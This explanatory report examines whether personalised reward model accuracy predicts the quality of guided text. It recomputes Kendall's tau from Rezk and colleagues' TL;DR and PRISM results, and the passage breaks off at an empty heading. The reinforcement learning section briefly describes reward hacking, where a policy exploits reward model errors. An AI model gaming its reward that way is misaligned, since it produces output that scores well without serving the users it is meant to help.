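# Does reward model accuracy predict how well a personalised language model performs?

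## Reward models, personalisation and Kendall's tau

A personalised language model adapts its writing to the person using it. If one reader wants a summary in two blunt sentences and another wants every caveat, a model trained on everyone's average taste suits neither very well. Most research on this problem starts by training a *reward model*, which gives each response a numerical score meant to reflect how much a person would like it. Researchers then use the scores to steer, select or train the language model that writes the responses, which they call the *policy*.

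Researchers usually compare personalisation methods by testing the reward model alone. They hold back some of a user's past choices and count how often the reward model's scores match those choices. If one method's scores match 85% of the time and another's 65%, will the first method produce better responses for that user?

Reward models can differ widely in accuracy. On one benchmark in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a reward model with no personalisation scored 84.96%, and a personalised one, LoRe, scored 65.60%. In the same paper, accuracy correlated only weakly with one measure of the steered language model's performance, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.08 to 0.31. Much of the literature nevertheless assumes that a more accurate reward model will also lead to better text.

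### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a response that a person chose and one that they rejected. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on chatbot answers. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that politics changes and recent sources are worth checking. The person chose the second answer. They may have preferred it for the correct name, the extra length or the polite hedge, but the pair doesn't show which. Only a large number of other pairs can separate those explanations.

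To get from choices to scores, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ the rejected one. If their rewards are equal, the probability of $y_w$ being chosen is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, and a lead of 3 to 95%, so the model allows for people choosing inconsistently when two responses have similar rewards. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. The reward model is typically a pretrained language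 model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a reward model can't learn their absolute level. Adding 10 to every score leaves each predicted probability unchanged. A raw reward of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the reward for another response to the same prompt.

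### Reward model accuracy

Reward model accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. For a user $k$ with a set $D_k$ of held-out pairs,

$$\text{accuracy}_k = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in D_k} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l)\big]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Coin flips score 50%. Real preferences are hard to predict, and respectable reward models can sit surprisingly close to that floor: Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured 64% for a public reward model from the Skywork series on Community Alignment, a preference dataset gathered in five countries.

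The formula uses only the sign of each gap, not its size. A reward model therefore gets 100% accuracy whether it scores every chosen response 0.001 or 5 above the rejected one. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) centre their analysis on this point, because some ways of using a reward depend heavily on the size of the gaps.

They also point out that the responses in a test set often come from other models or from people, while in reinforcement learning the reward model scores *on-policy* responses, meaning ones sampled from the policy under training. If the two differ a lot, accuracy on the test set may be a poor estimate of accuracy on on-policy responses.

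### Splitting the reward into shared and personal parts

A *global reward model* learns from all users' preferences together and has no user-specific part, so it works poorly when users disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response to a casual one and another with the opposite preference. Averaging the two gives both responses about the same reward, which matches neither user's preference. Training a separate reward model for each user avoids this averaging but leaves each model with too little data. In the experiments of *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), which introduced a method called PReF, separate models did poorly because they could not learn from other users' data.

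Most personalised reward models are a compromise between those extremes. They compute a reward $r_{\theta, z_k}(x,y)$ in which the parameters $\theta$ are common to everyone and a small set $z_k$ belongs to user $k$. The version in *LoRe* (2025) is the easiest to write down. A frozen language model turns the prompt and response into a vector $e(x,y)$ of $d$ numbers. A shared matrix $V$ has $K$ columns, each of them a direction in that vector space along which responses can score high or low. One can loosely imagine a column for brevity and another for formality, although nothing forces the learned columns to be so tidy. User $u$ then has $K$ weights, $w_u$, and the reward is

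$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V w_u$$

Eldagla and colleagues use $d = 4096$ and $K = 8$, so $V$ contains 32,768 numbers that all users share, and each user adds only eight. LoRe also requires each user's eight weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so each user is modelled as a weighted average of the same eight components.

For a new user with a handful of labelled pairs (the *support set*), the method freezes $V$ and fits only $w_u$, using the same Bradley-Terry likelihood as before. Fitting the eight numbers in $w_u$ takes far fewer labels than fitting 32,768. However, no choice of weights can capture what makes this user unusual if the shared columns of $V$ contain no direction for it.

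Evidence is mixed on whether personalising a reward model improves its predictions of a user's preferences. With fewer than ten answers per user, PReF gained 10–15% over a single shared reward in AUC-ROC, a measure of how well scores separate chosen from rejected responses. Eldagla and colleagues built a LoRe-style model with a population-wide term, then fitted the personal term for 60 unseen users from 5, 10, 25 or 50 pairs each. Adding the personal term never beat using the population's reward alone, and with 5 pairs it lowered accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points.

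Their method does find personal tastes when they exist. On synthetic users with planted preferences, a user's own reward scored 91%, compared with 52% for a single shared reward. They cannot tell whether the real users had little stable individual taste to learn, or had tastes that this kind of model cannot express. They also learned from the LoRe team that a preprocessing bug had affected the higher accuracies in the original paper, so LoRe's published lead deserves some caution.

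Other designs compress the user's history into a single vector, update the reward model's weights for each user, or paste the user's past comparisons into the reward model's prompt. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the pasting approach by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history, so that it described a user with the opposite preferences. Only 14% of the predictions that had been correct before the swap changed. Yet the history clearly affected the predictions, since including it raised a model's training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on shortcuts, such as the topics of the user's earlier questions. If so, these reward models can reach a high accuracy without having learned the user's taste, and there is little reason to expect their rewards to push new text towards it.

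### How a reward reaches the user

Even an accurate reward model scores text but does not generate it. The three common ways of using its scores to generate text differ considerably in what they require of the reward model.

**Reward-guided decoding** applies the reward while the policy is writing. Text comes out one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step $t$ the method takes the policy's $k$ most probable next tokens and gives each candidate $v$ the score

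$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda \, r(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward. The candidate with the highest score goes into the response. Say the policy gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3. Their log-probabilities differ by 0.69, so with $\lambda = 1$ the reward has to favour the second token by more than 0.69 to change the outcome. The reward model with gaps of 0.001 and an accuracy of 100% would leave this choice untouched. The reward also has to make sense for half-finished responses, whereas accuracy tests it on complete ones. Rezk and colleagues concentrate on this route because one unmodified policy can serve every user.

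**Best-of-N** samples $N$ complete responses from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Only the top response reaches the user, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter, and neither does most of the ranking. The method can only return responses that the policy could have generated anyway, and it takes roughly $N$ times as much computation per answer. Rezk and colleagues set it aside for personalised text because of the delay.

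**Reinforcement learning** changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy's parameters in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

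The second term penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without some restraint, the policy tends to learn responses that exploit errors in the reward model, a failure known as reward hacking. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) argues that personalised rewards are more vulnerable to it because they are based on so little feedback from each person. The other obstacle is that every user would need a training run and a stored set of parameters, which Rezk and colleagues regard as infeasible at scale.

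### Kendall's tau

With several methods in hand, there are two rankings to compare: one by reward model accuracy and one by *downstream performance*, the quality of what the policy writes once the reward has done its work. Kendall's tau measures how far the two agree. Take five invented methods:

| Method | Reward model accuracy | Quality of responses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 41 |
| B | 78% | 44 |
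| C | 72% | 40 |
| D | 66% | 45 |
| E | 60% | 39 |

Five methods make ten pairs. A pair is *concordant* if the method with the higher accuracy also has the higher quality, and *discordant* if it has the lower. A beats C on both columns, so A–C is concordant, and the same goes for A–E, B–C, B–E, C–E and D–E. The discordant pairs are A–B, A–D, B–D and C–D. Tau is the difference between the two counts divided by the number of pairs:

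$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{6-4}{10} = 0.2$$

Tau is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. If the rankings are unrelated, tau is zero on average. In the table, anyone choosing by accuracy would pick A, which ranks third on response quality, instead of D, which ranks first.

Tau is easier to interpret when converted to the chance that, for two methods picked at random, the one with the higher accuracy also performs better in use. If there are no ties, that chance is $(1+\tau)/2$. In the toy example, a tau of 0.2 gives 60%, which matches the six concordant pairs out of ten. The range reported by Rezk and colleagues, 0.08 to 0.31, becomes 54% to about 65%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. *Ties Matter* (2023), a paper on evaluating translation metrics, recommends reporting a proportion of this kind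 instead of tau because it is easier to read, and explicitly including tied pairs in the count.

Near-ties are also a problem, because tau gives a lead of a hundredth of a point the same weight as a lead of ten points. When several methods produce almost the same quality, part of the coefficient therefore reflects noise. Some papers also report Spearman's rho, which correlates the rank positions themselves and so penalises large displacements more heavily. On the toy table rho is 0.3, so rho and tau values are not interchangeable.

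### Tau over responses, tau over methods

Kendall's tau turns up in the reward model literature with two different meanings, and mixing them up would make nonsense of the results.

One meaning concerns the responses to a single prompt. A person ranks them, the reward model ranks them, and tau compares the two rankings. Every pair of responses is then a preference pair, concordant exactly when the reward model has it right, so without ties

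$$\tau = \text{accuracy} - (1 - \text{accuracy}) = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

Inverting $(1+\tau)/2$ converts an accuracy into a tau, and *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) sets out the algebra. An accuracy of 85% becomes a tau of 0.70, and 65% becomes 0.30. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging how well responses follow instructions, scores reward models this way, and one recent Skywork model averages 0.133 on it. That figure is a low accuracy expressed as a tau. Although it is close in size to 0.08 and 0.31, it does not show what a policy would write with that reward model's help.

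In the other meaning, which is the relevant one for comparing personalisation methods, the items ranked are whole methods, as in the toy table. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) computes this kind of tau between the accuracy of reward models and the results of the policies optimised against them. Even if five reward models each rank responses well, with a tau over responses above 0.6, the tau over the five methods can be zero.

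### How much a tau from a few methods can show

A tau over methods has as many data points as there are methods, and experiments in this field rarely have many. If the two rankings are in truth unrelated, tau still scatters around zero, with a standard error that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* gives (as a variance) by the formula

$$\text{SE}(\tau) = \sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

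If two rankings are unrelated, the standard deviation of tau is about 0.35 for 6 methods, 0.29 for 8 and 0.13 for 30. In the toy example, a tau of 0.2 is little evidence that the two rankings are related, because 49 of the 120 possible orderings of five methods give a tau at least that high.

For ten methods or fewer, the normal approximation is unreliable and exact counting works better. Eight methods have 40,320 possible orderings, and only 628 of them give a tau of 0.64 or higher, the lowest value that would pass the conventional two-sided 5% test. Each correlation in the 0.08 to 0.31 range is based on eight methods, so none of them, taken singly, is distinguishable from zero. But eight methods are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

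The formula is, if anything, generous, because it treats the methods as independent when some of those compared here are closely related. For instance, LoRe and LoRe-Alt are the same reward model trained on two different schedules.

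## Summary preferences on TL;DR: accuracy against the score used in decoding

Rezk and colleagues found the correlations of 0.08 to 0.31 on the simplest of the three datasets they used, a collection of Reddit posts with competing summaries. They posted the study on 28 December 2025 and revised it on 7 January 2026.

Rezk and colleagues say that fine-tuning a policy for each user takes orders of magnitude more computation than steering one shared policy as it generates text. If a company can only afford steering, it makes sense to judge a personalised reward model by how well it steers the policy. They therefore want anyone who proposes a reward model to specify how it will change the policy's behaviour and to test whether it does.

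Steering also adds computation, because the reward model has to score several candidate tokens at every step. In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimated that scoring ten candidates per token adds 47% for a 7-billion-parameter policy with a reward model about twenty times smaller, but 430% for GPT2-large, which is much closer in size to its reward model. Best-of-10 adds 900% in both cases, so steering saves more computation when the reward model is much smaller than the policy.

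### Methods and data

The study compares these methods:

- LoRe gives each user a weighted average of shared reward components. On the Reddit data it had only two components, and since the weights sum to one, a single number describes each user.
- PAL represents a user as an "ideal point", a mixture of shared prototypes, and scores a response by its distance from that point in a learned space.
- VPL compresses the user's labelled pairs into a vector, which the reward model reads alongside the response.
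- PReF multiplies a vector for the user by a vector of response features, much as a film recommender does with viewers and films.
- MPU and MPU-Avg give every user a small neural network of their own on top of a shared language model.
- P-DPO has no separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on preference pairs, with a few learned input vectors for each user.
- Global RM and Global RM-v2 learn from everybody's pairs together. Global RM reads its score off the last token, while Global RM-v2 averages a score over all tokens.
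- GenARM is also global, but its training produces a reward for each token.

The original PReF compares two complete responses and doesn't score either one alone, so guided decoding can't use it. Rezk and colleagues rebuilt it to score single responses, and their PReF results are for that version.

The Reddit dataset, TL;DR, has few users and many labels from each. Each item contains a post, two summaries and the identity of the annotator who chose between them. Ten users supplied about 2,097 pairs each for training, and 31 new users supplied 100 each. PRISM, the dataset of chatbot feedback, has more users and fewer labels from each, with 1,232 training users who gave about 22 pairs each and 139 new users. Pref-LaMP, which Rezk and colleagues built from the titles of research papers, has 485 training users and 126 new ones, with about 49 pairs each.

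All the reward models for TL;DR were based on the smallest model in SmolLM2, a family of small open language models. The policies were SmolLM2 models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters (the paper sometimes gives the smallest as 180 million). Experiments on the other two datasets used models from the larger Qwen2.5 family.

This version of TL;DR seems unusually easy to personalise. With 20 training annotators and 20 new ones, *LoRe* reported accuracies on the new annotators of 66–67% for its own method, 64–65% for PAL and 62–63% for VPL. Rezk and colleagues got 83%, 87% and 69% respectively. They had many more labels per training user, which may explain some of the gap. But they also describe their users' preferences as binary and stylistic, which suggests that the users fall into two groups.

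*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), which introduced P-DPO, used the same kind of split in its own TL;DR experiment, dividing the top ten annotators into a majority and a minority. An unpersonalised model agreed with the minority only 25% of the time, well below chance, while P-DPO reached about 90% for both groups. When users disagree this cleanly, a little information about each user helps a lot, so this is where a personalised reward should be most likely to help.

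### Policy accuracy

To see whether accuracy carries over to decoding, Rezk and colleagues introduced a second measure, *policy accuracy*. It uses the same kind of held-out preference pairs, but ranks the two responses by the combined score from guided decoding instead of by the reward alone:

$$\text{policy accuracy}_k = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in D_k} \mathbb{1}\big[s(x,y_w) > s(x,y_l)\big]$$

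For a personalised reward model, $s$ adds up the decoding score of every token in the response:

$$s_{\text{personal}}(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\Big[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_{\theta,z_k}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

A global reward model has the same formula without the user's part $z_k$. The baseline is the unguided policy, which the paper calls the prior. Its score is the average log-probability per token:

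$$s_{\text{base}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If guidance works, policy accuracy should rise above the baseline. But as written, the baseline formula averages log-probabilities over tokens, while the guided score sums them. Suppose the policy gives a 20-token summary an average log-probability of −2.0 per token and a 30-token summary −1.8. The baseline ranks the longer summary higher. The guided score ranks the shorter one higher, at −40 against −54, even if the reward is zero throughout. A reward model that contributes nothing can therefore put policy accuracy above or below the baseline, depending on whether users prefer shorter summaries.

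A constant in the reward causes a similar problem. Bradley-Terry training does not fix the absolute level of the scores, so one reward model may give every token 1 point more than another. With $\lambda = 1$, that adds 20 points to the shorter summary and 30 to the longer one. The extra point would not affect decoding, because every candidate for the next token would get it. Two reward models can therefore differ in policy accuracy even if the policy would write the same text with either one.

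Rezk and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation. Policy accuracy tests how well the decoding score ranks existing responses, but it doesn't test the text that decoding produces. They built Pref-LaMP for this reason.

### The TL;DR results

These are the average results for the new users, in percent:

| Method | Reward model accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M | Policy accuracy, 360M | Policy accuracy, 1.7B |
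|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 87.00 | – | – | – |
| LoRe | 82.56 | 81.09 | 81.09 | 81.01 |
| MPU-Avg | 77.83 | 52.91 | 52.96 | 52.94 |
| MPU | 76.76 | 49.96 | 54.36 | 55.12 |
| Global RM | 73.67 | 58.80 | 59.58 | 60.34 |
| VPL | 68.67 | 59.78 | 60.40 | 60.67 |
| PReF | 65.27 | 46.68 | 49.56 | 49.65 |
| GenARM | 53.67 | 53.06 | 61.56 | 62.59 |
| Global RM-v2 | 38.66 | 53.05 | 61.26 | 62.54 |
| Unguided policy | – | 62.00 | 61.57 | 64.60 |

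PAL is the most accurate reward model, but it doesn't support guided decoding, so it has no policy accuracy. LoRe is the second most accurate and keeps nearly all of its accuracy in the combined score. The other seven methods with TL;DR figures (P-DPO has none) fall below the unguided policy at all three sizes, although GenARM is only 0.01 points below it at 360M. Adding MPU's reward to the 1.7B policy lowers policy accuracy by more than nine points, even though MPU's reward model predicts 77% of users' choices.

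Rezk and colleagues report a Kendall's tau between the two kinds of accuracy of 0.31 for the smallest policy, 0.08 for the middle one and 0.09 for the largest. The averages in the table give different values. The count that follows is this report's own calculation, not the paper's. Eight methods have both figures, which makes 28 pairs. At 135M, LoRe beats the seven methods below it on both measures, so it contributes 7 concordant pairs. Moving down the table and comparing each method only with the less accurate ones, MPU-Avg contributes 2, MPU 1, Global RM 3, VPL 3, PReF none and GenARM 1. That makes 17 concordant pairs and 11 discordant ones:

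$$\tau = \frac{17 - 11}{28} \approx 0.21$$

The same count gives 12 concordant and 16 discordant pairs at both 360M and 1.7B, for a tau of about −0.14.

One possible explanation is that the paper correlated individual training runs instead of averages. LoRe's lead is large enough to remain despite the variation between runs, but the order of the other methods would become more random, which would raise a negative tau. The ordinary (Pearson) correlations are consistent with this explanation, since those calculated from the averages (0.42, 0.16 and 0.12) are almost the same as the published ones (0.41, 0.15 and 0.11).

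Which set of taus is right matters little for the main question. With eight unrelated methods, tau has a standard error of about 0.29, and all six values lie within about one standard error of zero. The paper's remark that the correlation weakens as the policy grows is just as uncertain, particularly since PRISM shows the opposite trend.

Tau also doesn't show whether the method with the most accurate reward model has the highest policy accuracy, which matters to someone choosing a method. Among the eight usable methods, LoRe is highest on both measures, so choosing by reward model accuracy would have been right. Reward model accuracy orders the other seven poorly, with only 10 of their 21 pairs concordant at 135M and only 5 at each of the two larger sizes. Five concordant pairs give a tau of −0.52, but about 14% of random orderings of seven methods would put tau at least that far from zero.

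GenARM and Global RM-v2 account for many of those discordant pairs. Their reward models are 54% and 39% accurate, yet their policy accuracies are nearly equal at every model size and vary by less than 0.1 points between training runs. The most likely reason is that their rewards are too small to matter in the sum, so both methods' policy accuracies reflect little more than the policy's own log-probabilities. If so, their nine-point deficit against the baseline at 135M would come mostly from the different treatment of length, and a method like MPU would rank below them because its reward had some influence on the sum.

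### Rewards for unfinished text

MPU's reward model is right about 77% of the time, but adding it to the policy gives a score that is right only 50–55% of the time. One reason could be that accuracy measures only the reward for a complete summary. In the decoding score of a 30-token summary, that reward is the last of 30 terms, and the other 29 are rewards for unfinished summaries.

Training on complete responses doesn't determine those other terms. Rashid and colleagues proved that a reward model which minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses can give any value to a partial one, because the loss doesn't include partial responses. In their extreme example, every token gets a reward of zero except the last, which gets the full score. Such a model could be 100% accurate, but in guided decoding it wouldn't change what the policy writes until the last token.

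The theorem describes what training allows, and real reward models generally behave better than that. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) introduced the decoding method that Rezk and colleagues use, and applied an ordinary reward model for complete responses to partial ones. The reward model had an accuracy of 74.58% on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. With its guidance, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model earned 19.56% more reward on average than without it. GPT-4 judged the guided responses at least as good in 64.33% of comparisons. This is better evidence than the increase in reward, because the same reward model both guided the responses and scored them.

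Rashid and colleagues measured how much guidance loses when the reward model never trains on partial text. They cut the training responses off at various points and trained the reward model on these fragments as well as the full responses, giving each fragment the label of the response it came from. This labelling is crude, since the first few words of a bad summary may be good. With enough data, however, the difference between two fragments' rewards comes to reflect the probability that a response beginning with the first fragment will beat one beginning with the second. Guided decoding needs this kind of forecast at each step.

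The TL;DR test used GPT2-large as the policy and a separate reward model as the judge. ARGS, which always takes the top-scoring token, earned an average reward of 1.57. Training the reward model on fragments raised the average to 2.06 under the same rule, and sampling tokens instead raised it to 2.36, about level with PPO's 2.41. GPT-4 rated the sampled summaries above those from ARGS 73% of the time. The advantage was smaller on dialogue, with 49% wins and 11% ties. Even so, the TL;DR result shows that training on fragments made the reward model much better at guiding decoding, an ability that accuracy on complete responses doesn't measure.

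There is no settled view of what the reward for half a response ought to mean. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes the reward of the best complete response that could still follow. GenARM avoids the choice by building the reward out of tokens from the start. In this design, which Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, introduced, the reward model is itself a language model $\pi_r$, and a response's reward is the sum of its log-probabilities:

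$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training still compares complete responses, but through these sums, so every token's reward contributes to the total. When they trained a model to prefer harmless answers, it gave high rewards to the tokens "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel". They proved that the restriction loses nothing in principle, since every ordinary reward function has a counterpart of this form that differs only by a constant for each prompt. *UniARM* (February 2026) developed the design further for cases with several competing objectives.

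Rezk and colleagues included GenARM partly to find out whether token-level rewards solve the problem. Since it showed the same gaps as the other methods, they suspect that partial responses don't fully explain the disconnect between learning preferences and guiding text. The TL;DR data give that suspicion little support, because GenARM predicted only 54% of users' choices there and so had learned hardly anything about their preferences that could guide the policy. A personalised reward model trained like GenARM but about as accurate as LoRe would be a much better test.

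### The scale of the reward

The other reason for the mismatch is the size of the rewards, which affects decoding but not accuracy.

Suppose two candidate tokens have log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.5, and the reward model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With $\lambda = 1$, the totals are −0.3 and −0.7, so decoding picks the first token. If all the rewards are multiplied by ten, the totals become 1.5 and 6.5, and decoding picks the second. The reward model's accuracy is the same because it still ranks every pair of responses the same way, but the policy's output changes.

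In this example, setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 would exactly undo the multiplication. Rezk and colleagues had to make similar adjustments because two reward models trained with the same algorithm can produce rewards of different magnitudes. On TL;DR, they tuned $\lambda$ separately for each trained model, choosing the value that gave the highest policy accuracy on held-out pairs from the training users.

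That tuning makes overall scale an unlikely explanation for MPU's poor result. With a large enough $\lambda$, the policy's log-probabilities stop mattering and the ranking follows the summed rewards alone. If those sums ranked summaries as well as the final reward does, MPU could have reached a policy accuracy of around 77%. It reached only 50–55%, which suggests that its rewards for unfinished summaries were poor. It's also possible that the search didn't include large enough values of $\lambda$, or that the value that suited the ten training users didn't suit the 31 new ones.

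A single $\lambda$ can't correct differences in reward scale within one model, and in a personalised reward model the scale can also differ between users. If one user's rewards for the two tokens above differ by 0.6 and another's by 6, then with $\lambda = 1$ the first user gets the policy's choice and the second gets the reward model's. Nothing obvious prevents this in MPU, where every user has a separate network. LoRe's weights, by contrast, are non-negative and sum to one, so no user's reward gap can exceed the largest gap among the shared components. This may partly explain why LoRe does so well in decoding, although the comparison can't separate this effect from those of LoRe's other differences.

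Tuning $\lambda$ on policy accuracy also has a drawback, because that measure doesn't penalise bad writing. When Khanov and colleagues increased the weight of the reward, the average reward rose to a peak and then declined, and at high weights the responses also drifted away from the prompt. LoRe's policy accuracy stays within two points of its reward model accuracy and barely changes between a 135M policy and one more than twelve times larger, as one would expect if the reward was outweighing the policy in the score. A score with that balance can rank finished summaries very well and still produce clumsy ones. For Pref-LaMP, where the policy had to generate text, Rezk and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by a combination of policy accuracy, fluency and word overlap with what the user had written.

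## PRISM: many users with few labels each

Rezk and colleagues had roughly 27,000 training pairs for PRISM and 21,000 for TL;DR. The PRISM pairs came from 1,232 people instead of ten, so each person supplied only about 22. The 139 new users had about 14.5 pairs each, which had to cover both fitting and testing. All the reward models used the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters (0.5B). The policies were Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B.

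### What 14 pairs say about a person

PRISM's participants rated responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100 instead of picking winners, and researchers turn those ratings into pairs afterwards. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) takes every possible comparison within a conversation turn, so four rated responses give six pairs. Those six pairs contain no more information than the four ratings, which are all about one prompt. If Rezk and colleagues formed their pairs in a similar way, a new user's 14.5 pairs may cover only a handful of prompts.

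Some pairs also reflect hardly any preference. Ratings of 71 and 70 produce a chosen and a rejected response, just as ratings of 95 and 20 do. *PEARL* (2026), which uses PRISM to test a method for selecting responses, kept only interactions with four candidate responses and a rating spread of more than 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. That left 5,011 of 27,151 interactions.

Participants also wrote their own prompts, so different users almost never judged the same pair of responses. PReF relies on users judging the same pairs to work out which of them have similar tastes. For its PRISM experiments, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* therefore replaced the human judgements with synthetic ones. Rezk and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini made these judgements from descriptions of the users, with exactly 50 simulated users for each of 1,809 pairs. PReF's published PRISM results therefore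 can't be compared with results on the real ratings, which Rezk and colleagues used.

Scarce labels should hurt most when a method has to learn many parameters for each user. LoRe had two weights per user on TL;DR and eight on PRISM, while LoRe-Alt had 20, which is more than the number of pairs a new user has. MPU fits a small neural network for each user. Its reward model was 77% accurate on TL;DR but only 49.66% accurate on PRISM's full test set, no better than chance.

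### The global model wins

These are the average results for the new users, in percent, with policy accuracies for the three larger policies:

| Method | Reward model accuracy, main results | Reward model accuracy, full test set | Policy accuracy, 1.5B | Policy accuracy, 3B | Policy accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global RM | 77.94 | 64.51 | 64.51 | 64.51 | 64.51 |
| PReF | 74.34 | 62.73 | 58.99 | 57.31 | 59.23 |
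| PAL | 70.74 | 62.51 | – | – | – |
| VPL | 68.35 | 60.31 | 65.71 | 64.03 | 63.79 |
| LoRe-Alt | 67.15 | 60.33 | 57.55 | 56.59 | 57.07 |
| LoRe | 65.95 | 56.53 | 57.07 | 57.07 | 57.55 |
| Global RM-v2 | 62.11 | 59.18 | 62.35 | 61.39 | 61.87 |
| MPU-Avg | 60.43 | 49.07 | 58.27 | 56.12 | 56.35 |
| MPU | 52.76 | 49.66 | 60.43 | 57.55 | 58.03 |

Global RM, which uses no information about individual users, has the most accurate reward model on both test sets. This may be partly because PRISM's participants share many preferences. *PRISM-X* (2026), which trained on PRISM and then recruited the same participants again, cites earlier work showing that these participants tend to dislike informality, whereas Reddit users like it. A global model can learn a shared preference like this from all 27,000 pairs. A personalised model can too, but it must also estimate each user's parameters from very few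 labels, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy by more than personalisation improves it.

According to the study's main text, VPL has the highest policy accuracy. The appendix supports this only for the 0.5B and 1.5B policies, because Global RM is ahead at 3B and 7B. The two differ by at most 1.2 points at the three larger sizes, so it would be fairer to call them level.

LoRe did far worse on PRISM than on TL;DR, where it was the only method that kept its accuracy in the combined score. At 7B, its three training runs gave identical policy accuracy, even though the accuracy of their reward models varied by several points. This suggests that LoRe's reward was too small to change many rankings, and that its 57.55% policy accuracy mostly reflects the policy's own log-probabilities.

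Rezk and colleagues report a Kendall's tau between reward model accuracy and policy accuracy of 0.17 to 0.29. It rises slightly as the policy grows, whereas on TL;DR it fell. Among the methods that support guided decoding, choosing the one with the most accurate reward model would still have worked well. That method, Global RM, has the highest policy accuracy at 3B and 7B and is a close second at 1.5B. PReF, which has the second most accurate reward model, would have been a poor choice because its policy accuracy ranks fourth at 7B, behind Global RM-v2, whose reward model is 12 points less accurate than PReF's in the main results.

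### One test pair per user

Measuring policy accuracy took a lot of compute, so Rezk and colleagues evaluated it on only part of the test set. A caption in their appendix mentions a single test sample per user, which would make 139 pairs. The percentages fit that number. For instance, LoRe's 57.55% is 80 out of 139. Every average in the main results also matches a whole number of correct answers out of 417, as expected if three training runs were each evaluated on the same 139 pairs. A percentage with two decimals would match a whole number out of 417 by chance only about one time in 24. The count of 139 is therefore a fairly safe inference.

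With 139 pairs, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{139}} \approx 0.042$$

or about 4 points. The paper's ± figures don't include this error. They describe how much the result changes when the model is trained again, and all the runs answer the same 139 questions. If those questions happen to suit one method, they will suit it in every run, and averaging over a hundred runs wouldn't help.

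All nine reward models are less accurate on the full test set than on the small sample, by 8 points on average. Global RM falls from 77.94% to 64.51%, a drop of more than three standard errors that is unlikely to be due to chance. The one pair per user in the small sample may not have been chosen at random. A separate result in *PEBS* (2026) also supports the lower figure. A global reward model built on the 7B Qwen2.5 model scored 64.00% on 5,402 pairs from 278 PRISM users not seen in training, and a 0.5B version scored roughly 3 points less.

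The order of the reward models changes much less than their scores between the two test sets. Of the 36 pairs among the nine methods, 33 have the same order on both. Rezk and colleagues are therefore right that their conclusion about Global RM still holds, although its lead over PReF shrinks to 1.8 points. The full-split results cover only reward model accuracy, so the same check isn't possible for policy accuracy.

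### How noise weakens a correlation

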